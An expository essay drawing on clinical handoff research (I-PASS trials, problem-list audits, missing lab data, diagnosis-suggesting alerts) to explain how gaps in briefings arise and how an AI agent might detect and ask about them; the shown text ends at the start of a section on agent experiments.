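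Chang and colleagues base their explanation on the psychology of communication. Speakers interpret their own words using everything they already know, so a vague phrase seems clear to them, and they overestimate how much the listener has understood. "We use vague language and assume people know what we're talking about," Arora said in Today's Hospitalist's *Problems with handoffs*. Boaz Keysar, the psychologist on the team, told UChicago Medicine that there is more miscommunication when the stakes are high, contrary to what one might expect. The study had no low-stakes group, so it supports only the weaker claim that high stakes did not remove the problem.

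An operator who briefs an agent is like the outgoing intern. If the psychological account is right, the operator's feeling that a brief is complete is weak evidence that it is, and an operator who is asked "Have you told me everything?" will often give an honest but mistaken yes. This is another reason for the agent to state its plan and assumptions, so that the operator can object. The gap between operator and agent may also be wider than the gap between two interns, who have similar training and work on the same wards. But an agent can read the entire chart before it starts, which few interns have time to do.

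The kind of information also mattered. Tasks got across 65% of the time and advice about what to expect or what to do if something happened 69% of the time, compared with 38% for plain facts about the patient. The interns chose what to say, so the tasks may simply have been easier to remember, but the pattern suggests that turning facts into instructions could be an easy improvement. In the blood thinner example, the surgeon gave the nurse a plain fact, that the wound had bled. The same warning could be written as an instruction: "If anyone wants to restart the blood thinner, call me first." If someone had put that in the chart, an agent could have followed it without knowing about the bleed.

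### How much a handoff leaves out

Chang and colleagues compared what two interns thought, but had no outside standard for what the handoff should have contained. Huber, Moyano and Blondon (2024), in *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, used a simulation where three senior doctors had agreed on the essential content for each case. Thirty doctors at the University Hospitals of Geneva each took over four patients on a simulated Friday evening. A nurse then phoned each doctor four times, twice about patients the doctor had not heard of. The doctors then had to leave early and hand all six patients to a colleague, played by a researcher.

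On average, the doctors passed on 51.9% of the essential items, and only 37.2% of what they said was on the experts' list. Individual doctors passed on between 16% and 68% of the essentials. Half of the doctors were supervisors, who had an average of 6.5 more years of experience than the residents but did no better. Huber and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors may leave more of their meaning implicit. If so, the staff who know most about a job may write briefs no more complete than their juniors' briefs.

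Doctors who talked for longer tended to cover more of the essentials, and a larger share of what they said was relevant. Among residents, however, the link between time and completeness was weak once the researchers excluded two unusual participants.

In 54% of the handoffs, the doctor gave no warning about what might go wrong or what to do about it. Such warnings were the kind of information communicated most successfully in Chicago. The I-PASS handoff programme, which hospitals have tested in trials, has a dedicated step for them.

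The sample was small and came from one hospital, where only two of the 30 doctors had any training in handoffs, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. The list of essentials is a matter of judgement. The three experts included no warning about complications for three of the eight cases, and Huber and colleagues acknowledge that expert opinions vary. Some of the "missing" half may therefore reflect differences of opinion about what the night doctor needed. Operators must also judge what an agent needs to know when they brief it, usually without three senior colleagues to help them decide.

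### What receivers ask

The receiver of a handoff could make up for omissions by asking about them. Rayo, Mount-Campbell and colleagues (2014), in *Interactive questioning in critical care during handovers*, analysed 133 patient handovers between doctors or nurses in three intensive care units. They counted how often the incoming clinician interrupted and sorted the remarks by type. Clinicians with more training interrupted less often, but a larger share of their remarks were questions that could reveal a mistaken assessment or action. Counting remarks alone would therefore have ranked clinicians with less training higher, and counting an agent's remarks could mislead in the same way.

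All groups phrased their challenges in the least assertive form, which contributed to misunderstandings, and nurses were less assertive than physicians. For example, a nurse who thinks a dose is too high might ask, "So we're staying on that dose?", and a tired colleague might hear a routine check and say yes. An agent that has grounds to doubt an order should state them, as in "The chart has no nursing entry after midnight. Has the wound bled?"

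Most questions in handoffs seek information rather than challenge what the other clinician has said. In the 2015 paper *Anybody on this list that you're more worried about?*, O'Brien, Flanagan and colleagues sorted 507 questions from recorded handoffs among nurses, nurse practitioners and doctors at a US veterans' hospital. The incoming clinicians asked 461 of them. About 47% of the questions concerned the patient's condition or response to treatment, such as "Is he diabetic?", and about 38% concerned the work of the coming shift. Only about 12% asked about the reasoning behind the patient's care. About 11% helped manage the conversation, for example by checking which patient the other person meant. Some questions fell into more than one group.

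The paper gives an average of just over 3.5 questions per patient, but its own totals, which include 50 handoffs covering 446 patients, work out to about ten questions per handoff and 1.1 per patient. Clinicians had to agree to the recordings, and those who did may ask more questions than others. O'Brien and colleagues cite at least two earlier studies in which receivers asked few questions.

In most of the exchanges that O'Brien and colleagues quote, one clinician asks about something the other has just said. One nurse heard that a patient's blood pressure was running in the 80s to low 90s and asked, "They're okay with that?" A doctor heard that a fever had gone away without treatment and asked whether no culture (a laboratory test for infection) had been done. Such questions don't arise about facts that nobody mentions. The question in the paper's title instead invites the outgoing clinician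 to search their memory of the whole list of patients. O'Brien and colleagues describe a receiver who asks it as unusually proactive.

The study could not determine how many of the questions exposed something the outgoing clinician should have said, so it does not estimate the chance that a question reveals a hidden fact. It found that outgoing clinicians rarely invited questions, even though US hospital accreditation rules call for an opportunity to ask them.

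Custom also governs when receivers speak. For *Medical handovers*, Harms, Stukker and colleagues (2025) filmed 12 simulated intensive care handovers, each 4 to 7 minutes long, between resident doctors at a Dutch teaching hospital. While the outgoing doctor went through the patient's identity, the reason for admission, the medical history and the events before admission, the incoming doctor said only things like "yes" and "okay". While the outgoing doctor described the patient's current state, the incoming doctor said something more substantial in eight handovers, though only once in four of those eight, and often had to talk over the other doctor. Most real questions came at the end. The outgoing doctor invited them in six handovers, and the incoming doctor began without an invitation in the other six. One invitation led to a question about allergies.

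Harms and colleagues conclude that both doctors follow an unwritten rule about when questions are appropriate. Twelve handovers with a manikin as the patient are weak evidence, and a real unit has more people and less time. However, the Geneva doctors behaved similarly when they received their first four patients. All of them asked questions, but only one summarised what they had heard, and only for one patient. Without a summary, the sender has little chance to notice a misunderstanding.

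A written brief to an agent usually has no closing phase for questions, which is when the Dutch doctors asked most of theirs. The operator sends the brief and turns to other work, and the agent may start at once. Operators could add this phase by having the agent read everything first and send its questions together before it takes any action that is hard to undo. If the agent replies only "Understood", the operator learns little about what it understood, just as the outgoing doctor learned little from "okay".

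### Records checked against a second source

In many tasks, an agent gets no spoken handoff and has only the record. Researchers have to compare a record with a fuller source to find out what it omits. King, Meyer and colleagues (2022) did this in *Accuracy of the electronic health record's problem list in describing multimorbidity*. They examined the problem list, the part of an electronic record that names a patient's current medical problems, which emergency doctors rely on when they treat people they have never met. They studied 200 patients aged 65 or over with heart failure who came to an emergency department in North Carolina in 2019. Reviewers compiled a list of each patient's conditions from doctors' notes, discharge summaries and records from other hospitals, and treated that list as correct.

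Two measures describe how well the problem list matched the review. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whose list includes it. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whose list correctly omits it. For the ten most common conditions, sensitivity ranged from 28.6% to 85.2%, while specificity was never below 96.7%. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

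| Condition | Patients who had it | Of these, on the list | All patients with no entry | Of these, had the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure (uncomplicated) | 180 | 140 | 60 | 40 (67%) |
| Obesity | 84 | 24 | 173 | 60 (35%) |
| Depression | 54 | 28 | 170 | 26 (15%) |
| Diabetes with chronic complications | 61 | 52 | 145 | 9 (6%) |

Because the list has high specificity and low sensitivity, an entry is usually good evidence that a patient has the condition, but a blank may be poor evidence that they don't. An agent that assumed patients had normal blood pressure because the list had no entry for high blood pressure would have been wrong for 40 of 60 patients. The list is better at recording high blood pressure than obesity, but a blank is more misleading for high blood pressure because nearly all of these patients had it. How far an agent can trust a blank therefore depends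 on both how common the condition is among such patients and how well staff keep the list.

For rare conditions, the same arithmetic can make a list look more reliable than it is. If 2% of patients have a disease and the list omits every case, 98% of the blanks are still correct, but the list is useless for finding the disease. King and colleagues found that blanks were right more than 90% of the time for all the less common conditions they examined, which is therefore weak evidence that the lists were complete. Entries for uncommon conditions were sometimes unreliable too. When the list named a solid cancer that had not spread, the chart review confirmed it in only 29% of cases.

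The reviewers took their standard from the charts, so every condition they found missing from the list was written down somewhere else. For obesity, they needed only the height and weight in the chart. An agent with access to all of this could have filled the gaps without asking anyone, but the audit did not test whether an agent would have looked. It also could not count conditions that no one had written down. The lists may be less complete than these figures suggest, because the sample included only patients whose list already named heart failure, and the reviewers could see the list while they worked.

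Problem lists become incomplete partly because nobody is responsible for maintaining them. *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention*, which tested alerts that repair problem lists, draws on earlier work in which researchers observed and interviewed 63 clinicians. Some had stopped updating the lists because they found them so incomplete, which led others to stop too. *Healthcare provider attitudes towards the problem list in an electronic health record* reports that clinicians also disagree about what belongs on a list. So when a condition is missing, the patient may not have it, the doctor may have forgotten to add it, or the doctor may have thought it too minor to list.

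Medication lists have similar gaps, even though they look more like complete inventories. In *Discrepancies in patients' medication lists from pharmacies in Sweden* (Hammar, Mzil and Eiermann, 2022), pharmacy students reviewed printed prescription lists with 327 patients at 13 pharmacies. For 106 patients (32%), the list lacked at least one prescription medicine. Of the 2,567 prescriptions on the lists, 10% were no longer current, 9% were duplicates and 3% had the wrong dose. There were nearly four faulty entries for each missing one, so an agent that looked only for omissions would have overlooked most of the errors. Counting both kinds, 78% of patients had at least one error in their list.

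The study checked the lists against the patients' own accounts, which may also be wrong. Hammar and colleagues note that the patients saw the list before they answered, which might explain why fewer missing medicines were found than in earlier Swedish studies. Sweden has since replaced the register behind these lists with a National Medication List, so the figures describe the older system.

The Swedish list is also incomplete by design, because it covers only prescriptions. Of the patients, 55% said they took medicines bought without one. Of the 100 who named them, 20 took anti-inflammatory drugs, most often ibuprofen, which can raise the risk of bleeding in someone on a blood thinner. Even if every prescription were guaranteed to be on the list, an agent would need to know what the list covers and ask the patient about other medicines.

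Asking patients can recover a great deal. Zakim, Brandberg and colleagues (2021), in *Computerized history-taking improves data quality for clinical decision-making*, had 410 people with chest pain answer a program's questions on a tablet while they waited in a Stockholm emergency department. The staff did not see the answers. The researchers then compared them with what the doctors wrote in the chart at the same visit, using only facts that a patient would have to supply:

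- In 213 charts, the doctor had not recorded where the pain was, or had described it too vaguely to place. The program had a location for every patient.
- In 224 charts, there was no entry about whether the pain spread to other parts of the body. The program lacked this for eight patients, six of them because of a programming error.
- To the program, 106 patients reported sweating. The charts of only 14 of them mentioned it.

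The chart and the program also often contradicted each other, though the count of blanks doesn't depend on which was right. Doctors had recorded pain that spread to the jaw or neck in 30 patients, and 80% of those patients told the program they had no such pain. Zakim and colleagues treat the program's version as more accurate, but their main institution owns the program, and people may describe a pain differently to a screen than to a doctor who can ask what they mean.

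A blank in these charts could mean that the doctor never asked, or that the doctor asked and did not write down the answer. An agent reading the chart later could not tell which had happened, so it would not know whom to ask. A doctor who had asked could supply the missing fact, but otherwise only the patient could. The program could ask every patient so many questions because they were waiting anyway, whereas a surgeon in the middle of a list of operations would not have answered them.

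### What the pattern of tests reveals

Missing entries can also carry information, as the account of informative missingness predicts. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, tested this on the records of all 669,452 patients whom two large Boston hospitals treated over one year. For each of 272 laboratory tests, they examined whether ordering the test, whatever its result, was related to the patient's survival three years later. After allowing for age, sex and race, they found a relation for 233 tests (86%). For 211 of these, patients who had the test were less likely to survive, presumably because doctors order such tests when they are worried. For the other 22, which included cholesterol tests, patients who had the test were more likely to survive. Doctors at these hospitals typically order such tests at routine check-ups.

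They then compared the result of each test with its timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test of the same kind. For 174 tests, the result, the timing or both improved the prediction of survival, and timing did better than the result for 118 of them. For example, 85.4% of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am were alive three years later, compared with 93.0% of patients with an abnormally low count at 4 pm. The hour predicts survival because doctors seldom order blood tests in the middle of the night for people who seem well.

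An agent could use such traces to detect an unmarked gap. Suppose that in the blood thinner example the chart shows a normal blood count from three in the morning, with no note explaining why it was ordered. An agent that read only the result would be reassured. But the time of the order suggests that somebody was worried, and the agent could ask who ordered the test and why. The trace would not identify the bleed, and there would be no trace at all if the surgeon had looked at the wound and decided against a test.

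Agniel and colleagues studied groups of patients, so their figures cannot show how often an unusual test order points to an unrecorded event. They also analyzed each test separately. The timing of a single test can reflect everything else a doctor knows about the patient, so a reader who already has the rest of the chart should learn less from it.

A blank in a patient's record sometimes means that nothing was wrong. In *Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models*, Sun, Engelhard and colleagues (2024) used 105,198 hospital stays at Duke University Hospital to predict which patients would die or need intensive care within 12 hours. For seven of the 12 laboratory tests in their models, about 90% of the values were missing. They compared several ways to handle the blanks, and those that allowed for the possibility that a missing value carries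 information about the patient did better. Among models that looked at one period at a time, the best approach carried forward the patient's last result, or filled in a normal value if there was none. This in effect assumes that doctors would have ordered the test if they had been concerned. Models that followed each patient over time generally did better still, and they worked best when they could treat "unknown" as a separate state.

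The blanks at Duke were often reassuring because a doctor had probably seen no need for the test. A blank for high blood pressure in North Carolina was misleading because staff knew about the condition but had not listed it. Before an agent interprets a blank, it needs to know whether staff more likely decided not to look or failed to write something down.

The size of a record does not reliably indicate its completeness. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients in the fourth class of a standard scale of ill health had about five times as many days with laboratory results as those in the healthiest class. But sicker patients also have more facts that a record can omit. In the North Carolina audit, the problem list missed an average of 0.5 conditions for patients who had two and 2.9 for patients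 who had eight.

Staff also monitor some groups of patients more than others, which makes a missing measurement harder to interpret. *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data* (Shi, Hubbard and colleagues, 2025) analysed the first 24 hours of intensive care for 23,426 patients at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. After adjustment for how ill the patients were and for other characteristics, staff took the temperature of white patients 11.7 times on average and that of Black patients 9.7 times. Patients aged 65 or over had 12.2 temperature readings, compared with 9.7 for those aged 18 to 30. The difference in blood pressure readings was smaller, with 34.2 for white patients, 32.8 for Black patients and 32.4 for Hispanic patients.

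The study's title attributes these differences to implicit bias, but the records contain no reasons for them. Severity scores adjust only roughly for how ill patients were, and patients in different groups may have had different illnesses or been in units with different routines. Whatever the cause, an agent that took sparse monitoring as a sign that staff were not worried would be more likely to judge Black patients to be at low risk than white patients who were just as ill.

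Shi and colleagues also used the number of readings and gaps to predict death within the next 12 hours. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a model using only these patterns scored 0.76. A model using the patients' characteristics and the values of their readings and tests scored 0.85, and adding the patterns raised this only to 0.86. An agent with a full chart would therefore gain little for this prediction by also counting the readings, and the unequal monitoring reflected in those counts would affect its predictions.

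An agent could instead compare the record with the schedule and count any missing reading as a gap, regardless of the patient. Shi and colleagues did this for vital signs, which nurses were expected to record every hour. In every age, sex and racial group for which they report a figure, more than 60% of the hourly temperature readings were missing. An agent that asked about each of these gaps would overwhelm the nurses with questions.

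## Trials in hospitals: structured handoffs and alerts that ask for missing entries

Hospitals have tried more selective remedies than asking about every blank. Many now train clinicians to go through a fixed list of topics at each handoff. Some have used software that looks for signs of an unrecorded diagnosis and prompts a clinician to add it. Researchers have tested both on thousands of patients, measuring errors or quality of care as well as what clinicians said and wrote.

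### What each part of I-PASS is for

I-PASS is the most studied handoff programme. The letters stand for five elements the outgoing and incoming clinicians cover for each patient. The second column below follows AHRQ's training page, and the third gives the omission each element seems best suited to prevent.

| Element | What the clinicians cover | Omission it can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | Whether the patient is stable, unstable or a "watcher", who may get worse | How worried the sender is |
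| Patient summary | What led to the admission, what has happened since, and the treatment plan | Recent events and the reasons for the plan |
| Action list | Tasks, with deadlines and the person responsible for each | Tasks that nobody has taken on |
| Situation awareness and contingency planning | What is going on, and what to do if something happens | Warnings the sender would not think of unprompted |
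| Synthesis by receiver | The receiver sums up, asks questions and restates the main tasks | Facts the sender left out or the receiver misunderstood |

Clinicians tend to cover the first three elements in some form even without a template. The last two are less common, and they are the most likely to reveal a fact the sender did not think to mention.

In contingency planning, the sender has to say what might go wrong. A surgeon who is asked what there is to know about a patient may leave out a small bleed that has stopped, but when asked what might go wrong tonight, may say, "If the wound bleeds again, hold the blood thinner and call me." From "again," the receiver learns that the wound has already bled. An operator could add a similar question to an agent's brief, such as "What would make it a mistake to carry out this task?"

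The receiver's synthesis gives the sender something to correct. Suppose the incoming nurse says, "Stable, wound fine, blood thinner restarts in the morning." A colleague who knows about the bleed can notice this error more easily than they could notice that they had left the bleed out of their own account. Similarly, an agent can write back what it believes before it acts, including what it assumes to be normal. But this only works if the person who reads the summary knows the missing fact. The day doctor who assigned the task to the agent didn't know about the bleed and would have found nothing wrong with the summary.

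### Nine hospitals, before and after

Amy Starmer, a paediatrician at Boston Children's Hospital, led the main studies of I-PASS. Her team first tried an earlier version on two children's wards, where medical errors fell from 33.8 to 18.3 per 100 admissions, according to *Use of structured handoff protocols for within-hospital unit transitions* (McCarthy, Motala and colleagues, 2025). The team then revised the programme, introduced it in nine hospitals and published the results in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014).

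The study covered 10,740 admissions and handoffs by residents (doctors in training). It defined a medical error as any failure in the process of care, and a preventable adverse event as harm that better care could have avoided.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable adverse events per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Non-preventable adverse events per 100 admissions | 3.0 | 2.8 |
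| Minutes of spoken handoff per patient | 2.4 | 2.5 |

That is one fewer error for about every 18 admissions and one fewer preventable injury for about every 71. All nine written and all five spoken elements the researchers looked for became more common. The changes in the last two rows were not statistically significant, so the residents passed on more information in about the same time.

The study compared each hospital only with itself at an earlier date. It had no comparison group of hospitals that kept their old handoffs over the same months, so it could not measure how far errors would have fallen without the programme. Other changes in the meantime, such as new software or another safety campaign, could have contributed to the result. People may also take more care when they know that researchers are studying their handoffs.

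The rate of non-preventable harm stayed steady, which is some evidence against two other explanations for the results. If the later patients had simply been healthier, or if the reviewers had searched less thoroughly, that rate should also have fallen. The steady rate does not rule out the effect of another safety campaign, which would also have reduced mainly preventable harm.

Results also varied by hospital. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals and rose at one, according to AHRQ's *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a 2025 review of the evidence on handoffs. The review also reports no change in the rate of medication errors. This matters for the blood thinner, because restarting a drug too soon is a medication error.

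Besides the template, the programme included a two-hour workshop and an hour of role play for residents, feedback from senior doctors who watched handoffs, and a campaign at each hospital to change its culture. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of the five elements from the effect of the added attention.

### Better handoffs, uncertain benefit to patients

Later studies agree that I-PASS improves handoffs but disagree about whether patients benefit. *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest gains, from 32 hospitals that introduced the programme between 2015 and 2017. The share of observed handoffs with good spoken contingency plans rose from 29% to 78%, and the share with good summaries by the receiver rose from 31% to 83%. Residents reported 47% fewer cases of harm from poor handoffs.

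However, the residents who reported the harm had taken the training, and the senior doctors who judged the handoffs championed the programme, so both groups had reason to expect an improvement. Several of the researchers also own shares in a company that trains hospitals in I-PASS, although they designed the study before the company existed and left the analysis to statisticians with no stake in the company.

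Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, tested an adapted version of I-PASS at two trauma centres. In a survey before it was introduced, 59% of the staff who responded said that missing handoff information sometimes or often left them unsure about a clinical decision. Staff complained in particular about unclear plans for antibiotics and blood thinners, so the team added a field for each to the template. An agent reading such a handoff would at least have found the surgeon's current plan for these drugs.

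Eight of nine elements were more common 18 months later. But Stenquist and colleagues found no significant difference in readmissions, infections, blood clots or delirium between 1,012 patients from before the change and 972 from afterwards. They point out that many things besides handoffs affect these outcomes and that their sample may have been too small. They also checked only whether an entry was present, so an inaccurate blood thinner plan would have counted as an improvement. There is some evidence that accuracy can improve too. *So many ways to be wrong*, a study of transfers from operating rooms to intensive care, found that handoffs became more complete and more accurate after the hospital introduced a structured tool.

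Two randomised trials of I-PASS address the main weakness of the earlier studies. Both used a stepped-wedge design, in which all units adopt the programme in random order and those still waiting serve as a comparison over the same months. *Effect of standardized handoff curriculum on improved clinician preparedness* (Parent, LaGrone and Albirair, 2018) covers eight intensive care units in the United States. Clinicians there felt better prepared for their shifts, but patients spent as long in intensive care and on ventilators as before. In the other trial, in six children's intensive care units in Argentina, staff followed the handoff format much more closely under the programme, but the rate of preventable adverse events was 60.4 per 1,000 days in hospital both with and without it. Given the statistical uncertainty, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about a quarter to a rise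 of about a third.

Trials of SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation), another common template, leave a similar doubt. McCarthy and colleagues describe a German trial with an unusually careful comparison. Doctors in seven intensive care wards used a tablet with an SBAR checklist in some periods and, in others, a tablet with a checklist about matters such as insurance and vaccination, so the novelty of the device could not explain any difference in outcomes. Over 1,038 admissions, the researchers found no significant difference in deaths, length of stay or returns to intensive care.

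AHRQ still rates the evidence that I-PASS reduces errors and harm as moderately certain. The rating would have been low based on study design alone, but the reviewers raised it, partly because similar methods work in fields such as aviation and because the theory behind the programme is strong. They acknowledge that nearly all the evidence of benefit comes from the programme's developers, and that studies with stronger designs more often found no benefit. They defend the rating partly on the grounds that the later studies measured outcomes such as length of stay, which handoffs barely affect. This defence applies less well to the Argentine trial, which counted preventable harm directly.

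It is therefore well established that a template leads people to pass on more of what they know, but less certain that this prevents harm. Hospitals' other safeguards may be one reason the effect on harm is unclear. For example, a nurse may notice fresh blood on a dressing even if the handoff didn't mention bleeding. When an AI agent places an order itself, there may be fewer people to catch a mistake before it affects the patient, so a more complete handoff could matter more than these trials suggest, though none of them tested this.

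### What a template does without the rest of the programme

An operator briefing an agent is unlikely to run workshops and a culture campaign, so it helps to know what a checklist achieves on its own. Nasiri, Lotfi and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of a structured handover checklist for intraoperative staff shift changes*, came close to isolating this in two Iranian hospitals. They trained operating-room staff in what a handoff should contain, then observed some handoffs with a checklist on the wall and some without. Without the checklist, scrub staff, who pass instruments to the surgeon, left out 15% of the expected information on average, which was not a significant improvement on the period before training. With the checklist, they left out 12%.

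The study was small and not randomized, but it suggests that a visible checklist helps more than a reminder to be thorough. Handoffs between scrub staff took longer with the checklist, about 128 seconds compared with 92 before the study. *Meta-analyses of the effects of standardized handoff protocols* (Keebler, Lazzara and Patzer, 2016) also found improvements across many studies, but cautions that structured handoffs can take longer and that people still leave things out.

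A template also works only if staff keep filling it in. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* (Kapuria, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at a busy American city hospital that added a form based on I-PASS to the electronic record but could not offer the full training programme. In a survey, 79% of the clinicians who responded were satisfied with handoffs during the pilot, but staff used the form only 45% of the time and stopped using it when the pilot ended.

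The researchers then interviewed 13 of the clinicians. Several resented writing entries that they suspected the night staff never opened, and one described "a ton of work with very little to no improvement in handoff." Most preferred sending a chat message about the few patients who worried them, because the form required an entry for every patient, including the stable ones. Chat also let them see whether a colleague had answered.

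Operators who fill in a form for an agent may lose patience for the same reason. An agent will read every entry, however stable the patient, so any wasted effort is likely to be the operator's. The agent could help by stating which entries it used and how they changed its plan, and by dropping fields that never affect the plan. Even a diligent operator can treat the form as a chore. *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition*, a 2026 review, concludes that a template's value depends partly on whether staff use it to convey uncertainty that the receiver can act on, or merely to complete a form. "Wound not checked since midnight" would help an agent more than "wound: OK" copied from the previous evening.

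Staff can also stop using individual elements of a handoff. In the orthopaedic programme, they recorded contingency plans less often over time. Stenquist and colleagues suggest that staff may not have understood the term, or that most of their patients were too stable to need a plan. The researchers also think staff labelled too few patients as watchers (only 1.6%). If staff fill in the routine fields but neglect those about possible problems, a form can look nearly complete and still lack an important warning.

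### Software that infers a missing diagnosis

A handoff template relies on the sender's memory. Adam Wright, a researcher at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, and his colleagues instead used software to search patients' records for diagnoses that were probably missing from the problem list. Few systems that hospitals have tested in large trials come closer to an agent that looks for information it was not given.

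An example from the team's earlier work shows how the method operates:

1. The software reads a patient's laboratory results, drugs and billing codes. It finds a long-term blood sugar measure (HbA1c) of 9.2%, which is high, and a prescription for metformin, a diabetes drug.
2. A rule written in advance treats this combination as strong evidence of diabetes.
3. The software checks the problem list and finds no entry for diabetes.
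4. During the next visit, it shows the clinician the evidence and suggests adding the diagnosis.
5. The clinician adds it, states that the patient does not have diabetes, or ignores the suggestion.

The method flags gaps that would otherwise go unmarked. The problem list alone does not show that diabetes is missing, but the list is inconsistent with the rest of the record. The software does not decide whether the patient has diabetes, because the drug and the result could each have another explanation. Wright's team designed the rules to keep false alarms rare, which meant missing some patients who did have the condition.

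*A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention* describes the larger trial, which used alert rules for 12 heart, lung and blood diseases. Diabetes was not among them. Four American health systems took part between 2016 and 2017, and each randomly assigned its clinicians to see the alerts or not. For clinicians who did not see them, the software logged when an alert would have appeared. The trial therefore had a comparison group from the same period, unlike the nine-hospital study of handoffs.

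| Condition missing from the list | Added without an alert | Added with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| High blood fats | 3.2% | 32.6% |
| High blood pressure | 2.6% | 18.2% |
| Heart failure | 0.6% | 11.7% |
| Heart attack | 0.3% | 9.3% |
| All 12 conditions | 2.3% | 22.1% |

Clinicians rarely fill gaps in a list unprompted, as the left-hand percentages show. The alerts made a large difference for every condition. After adjustment for earlier differences, clinicians who saw them added 4.6 times as many diagnoses overall as those who did not. But high blood fats accounted for well over half of the additions. Excluding that condition, clinicians acted on about 15% of the opportunities. They were least likely to add a past heart attack, one of the most serious conditions on the list.

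Wright and colleagues did not check whether the added diagnoses were correct, though they believed most were. The alerts also never suggested removing an entry, so they could not help with lists that were cluttered or out of date.

### Fuller lists, the same care

The team had expected more complete lists to lead to better care, and tested this at one of the four health systems, in Boston, using standard quality measures. Among patients with high blood pressure, 62.9% had it under control in the group without alerts and 62.0% in the group with them. Among patients with high blood fats, 37.1% without alerts and 37.4% with them had a cholesterol test. The only difference that was statistically significant on its own was among patients with coronary artery disease, of whom 66.9% without alerts and 72.2% with them received drugs to lower blood fats. Even that difference could have been chance,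 given how many measures the researchers compared.

They suggest several explanations. Many lists still had gaps after the trial, and the quality measures may not capture good care well. Other software in Boston recommended treatments based on the problem list, but clinicians seldom followed the recommendations.

How the software found gaps may also have limited the benefit. It inferred diagnoses from drugs, tests and billing codes, which exist because somebody had already noticed the condition or begun to treat it. For example, a patient on metformin with no diabetes entry is already receiving a diabetes drug. Adding the diagnosis to the list therefore changes few decisions, and information that changes no decision has no value under the rule for asking. A missing entry could matter much more to someone who doesn't know the patient and relies on the list, such as an emergency doctor, or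 to an agent, but the trial did not measure that.

An agent could use the same method in the blood thinner case. If the chart mentions no bleeding but shows a falling blood count, an order for extra dressings and a repeated clotting test, the agent could ask about the mismatch. It could also read free-text notes, which the trial's software did not. Wright and colleagues suggest that software able to interpret notes might find more missing diagnoses with fewer false alarms. But the method works only if someone recorded something that hints at the missing entry.

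### Why nobody repairs the list

In earlier interviews with Wright's team, clinicians described what the researchers call a "tragedy of the commons". The phrase comes from the example of herders who ruin a shared pasture because each gains from adding another animal while all of them bear the damage. A problem list deteriorates through neglect instead, because a doctor who updates it spends their own time, and most of the benefit goes to whoever treats the patient next. As entries go missing, colleagues stop consulting the list, so an update helps fewer people and each doctor has even less reason to make one.

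An alert makes the list easier to update but does not make anyone responsible for it. Wright and colleagues describe a separate study in which a hospital paid residents $1.45 per chart to confirm whether patients on a software-generated list had lost their spleen. This was at least twice as effective as an alert during a visit. Payment probably helped, but the setting may have helped too, because the residents had agreed to do this one job and had no patient waiting.

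The same decline could affect any record that staff share with agents. An agent could help to break the cycle by doing the tedious work of maintaining the list. But it could also speed up the cycle if it adds its own guesses as confirmed facts, because the first few errors that staff discover will give them a new reason to distrust the whole list. The Boston software avoided this by leaving the entry to a clinician. An agent that writes to a record itself could label its inferences as unconfirmed and name the evidence for each.

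### What happens to attention

Clinicians accepted the alerts in this trial more often than in many other published studies of decision support, and Vanderbilt later set an acceptance goal of only 30% for alerts that interrupt a clinician's work. Clinicians still left the list unchanged on 77.9% of the occasions when the software found a gap.

That figure combines different reactions. Some clinicians will have rejected an alert because they knew something that was missing from the record. For example, a patient may take a drug for an unusual reason, or a specialist may have ruled out the diagnosis in a conversation that nobody recorded. Clinicians are right to override the alert in such cases. But the team had found few false alarms in early tests, so they had expected clinicians to accept more of the suggestions. They think that some clinicians did not read the alerts, or did not regard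 the list as important or as their job.

The researchers also suspect alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to warnings because they see too many. Clinicians override many of the other alerts they get from the electronic record, so they may dismiss a useful one too. Repetition can make this worse. At three of the sites, clinicians could stop an alert from returning by acknowledging it. At the fourth, a Pennsylvania hospital, it kept returning until somebody resolved the problem. The sites differed in too many other ways for the researchers to tell whether this mattered, or whether alerts that interrupted people worked better than those that did not.

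An agent's questions compete for people's attention with everything else, including questions from other software. In the earlier calculation for the blood thinner, a question with a 60% chance of bringing out the missing fact was worth asking. If staff responded to it as rarely as they did to these alerts, the chance would be 22%, and the question would not quite be worth asking. A question about a dose due in ten minutes should get more attention than a suggestion to tidy a list. Still, an agent should record a "no" with its reason and not ask again unless something has changed. It should also make the answer take effect at once. In Boston and Oregon, clinicians could act on the suggestion from within the alert, but at the other two sites they had to make the entry separately.

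### The shared room

An agent can produce templates, summaries and checks for contradictions, often faster than a person can, but the circumstances in which I-PASS worked are harder to reproduce. The sender and receiver talked while the sender still remembered the night's events and could answer questions immediately. By the time an agent writes its summary, the night nurse may be asleep, and the summary may go to a manager who cannot tell whether it is right. To get the benefit of a read-back, a hospital would have to start the agent's task before the shift ends, so that the summary reaches the person who was there.

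Clinicians who receive a handoff also know things that no template covers. A resident knows which surgeon plays down complications and which ward's notes tend to be late, and can walk over to look at the dressing. In the interviews by Kapuria and colleagues, one clinician said night staff cover about 100 patients and need to know whom the day team is worried about. A two-word warning is enough for them because they can go and see the patient, but an agent would also need to know what the worry is or whom to send.

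## Experiments with AI agents: whether they notice a gap and ask about it

In experiments with AI agents, researchers can remove a fact from a task and see whether the agent asks for it. In studies of clinical handoffs, researchers can rarely be sure what a clinician should have said. Experimenters can also run the same task with the fact restored, to separate failures caused by the gap from those caused by the task's difficulty. The experiments range from gaps that are easy to see to gaps that leave no trace in the record.

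### A deletion with both versions in view

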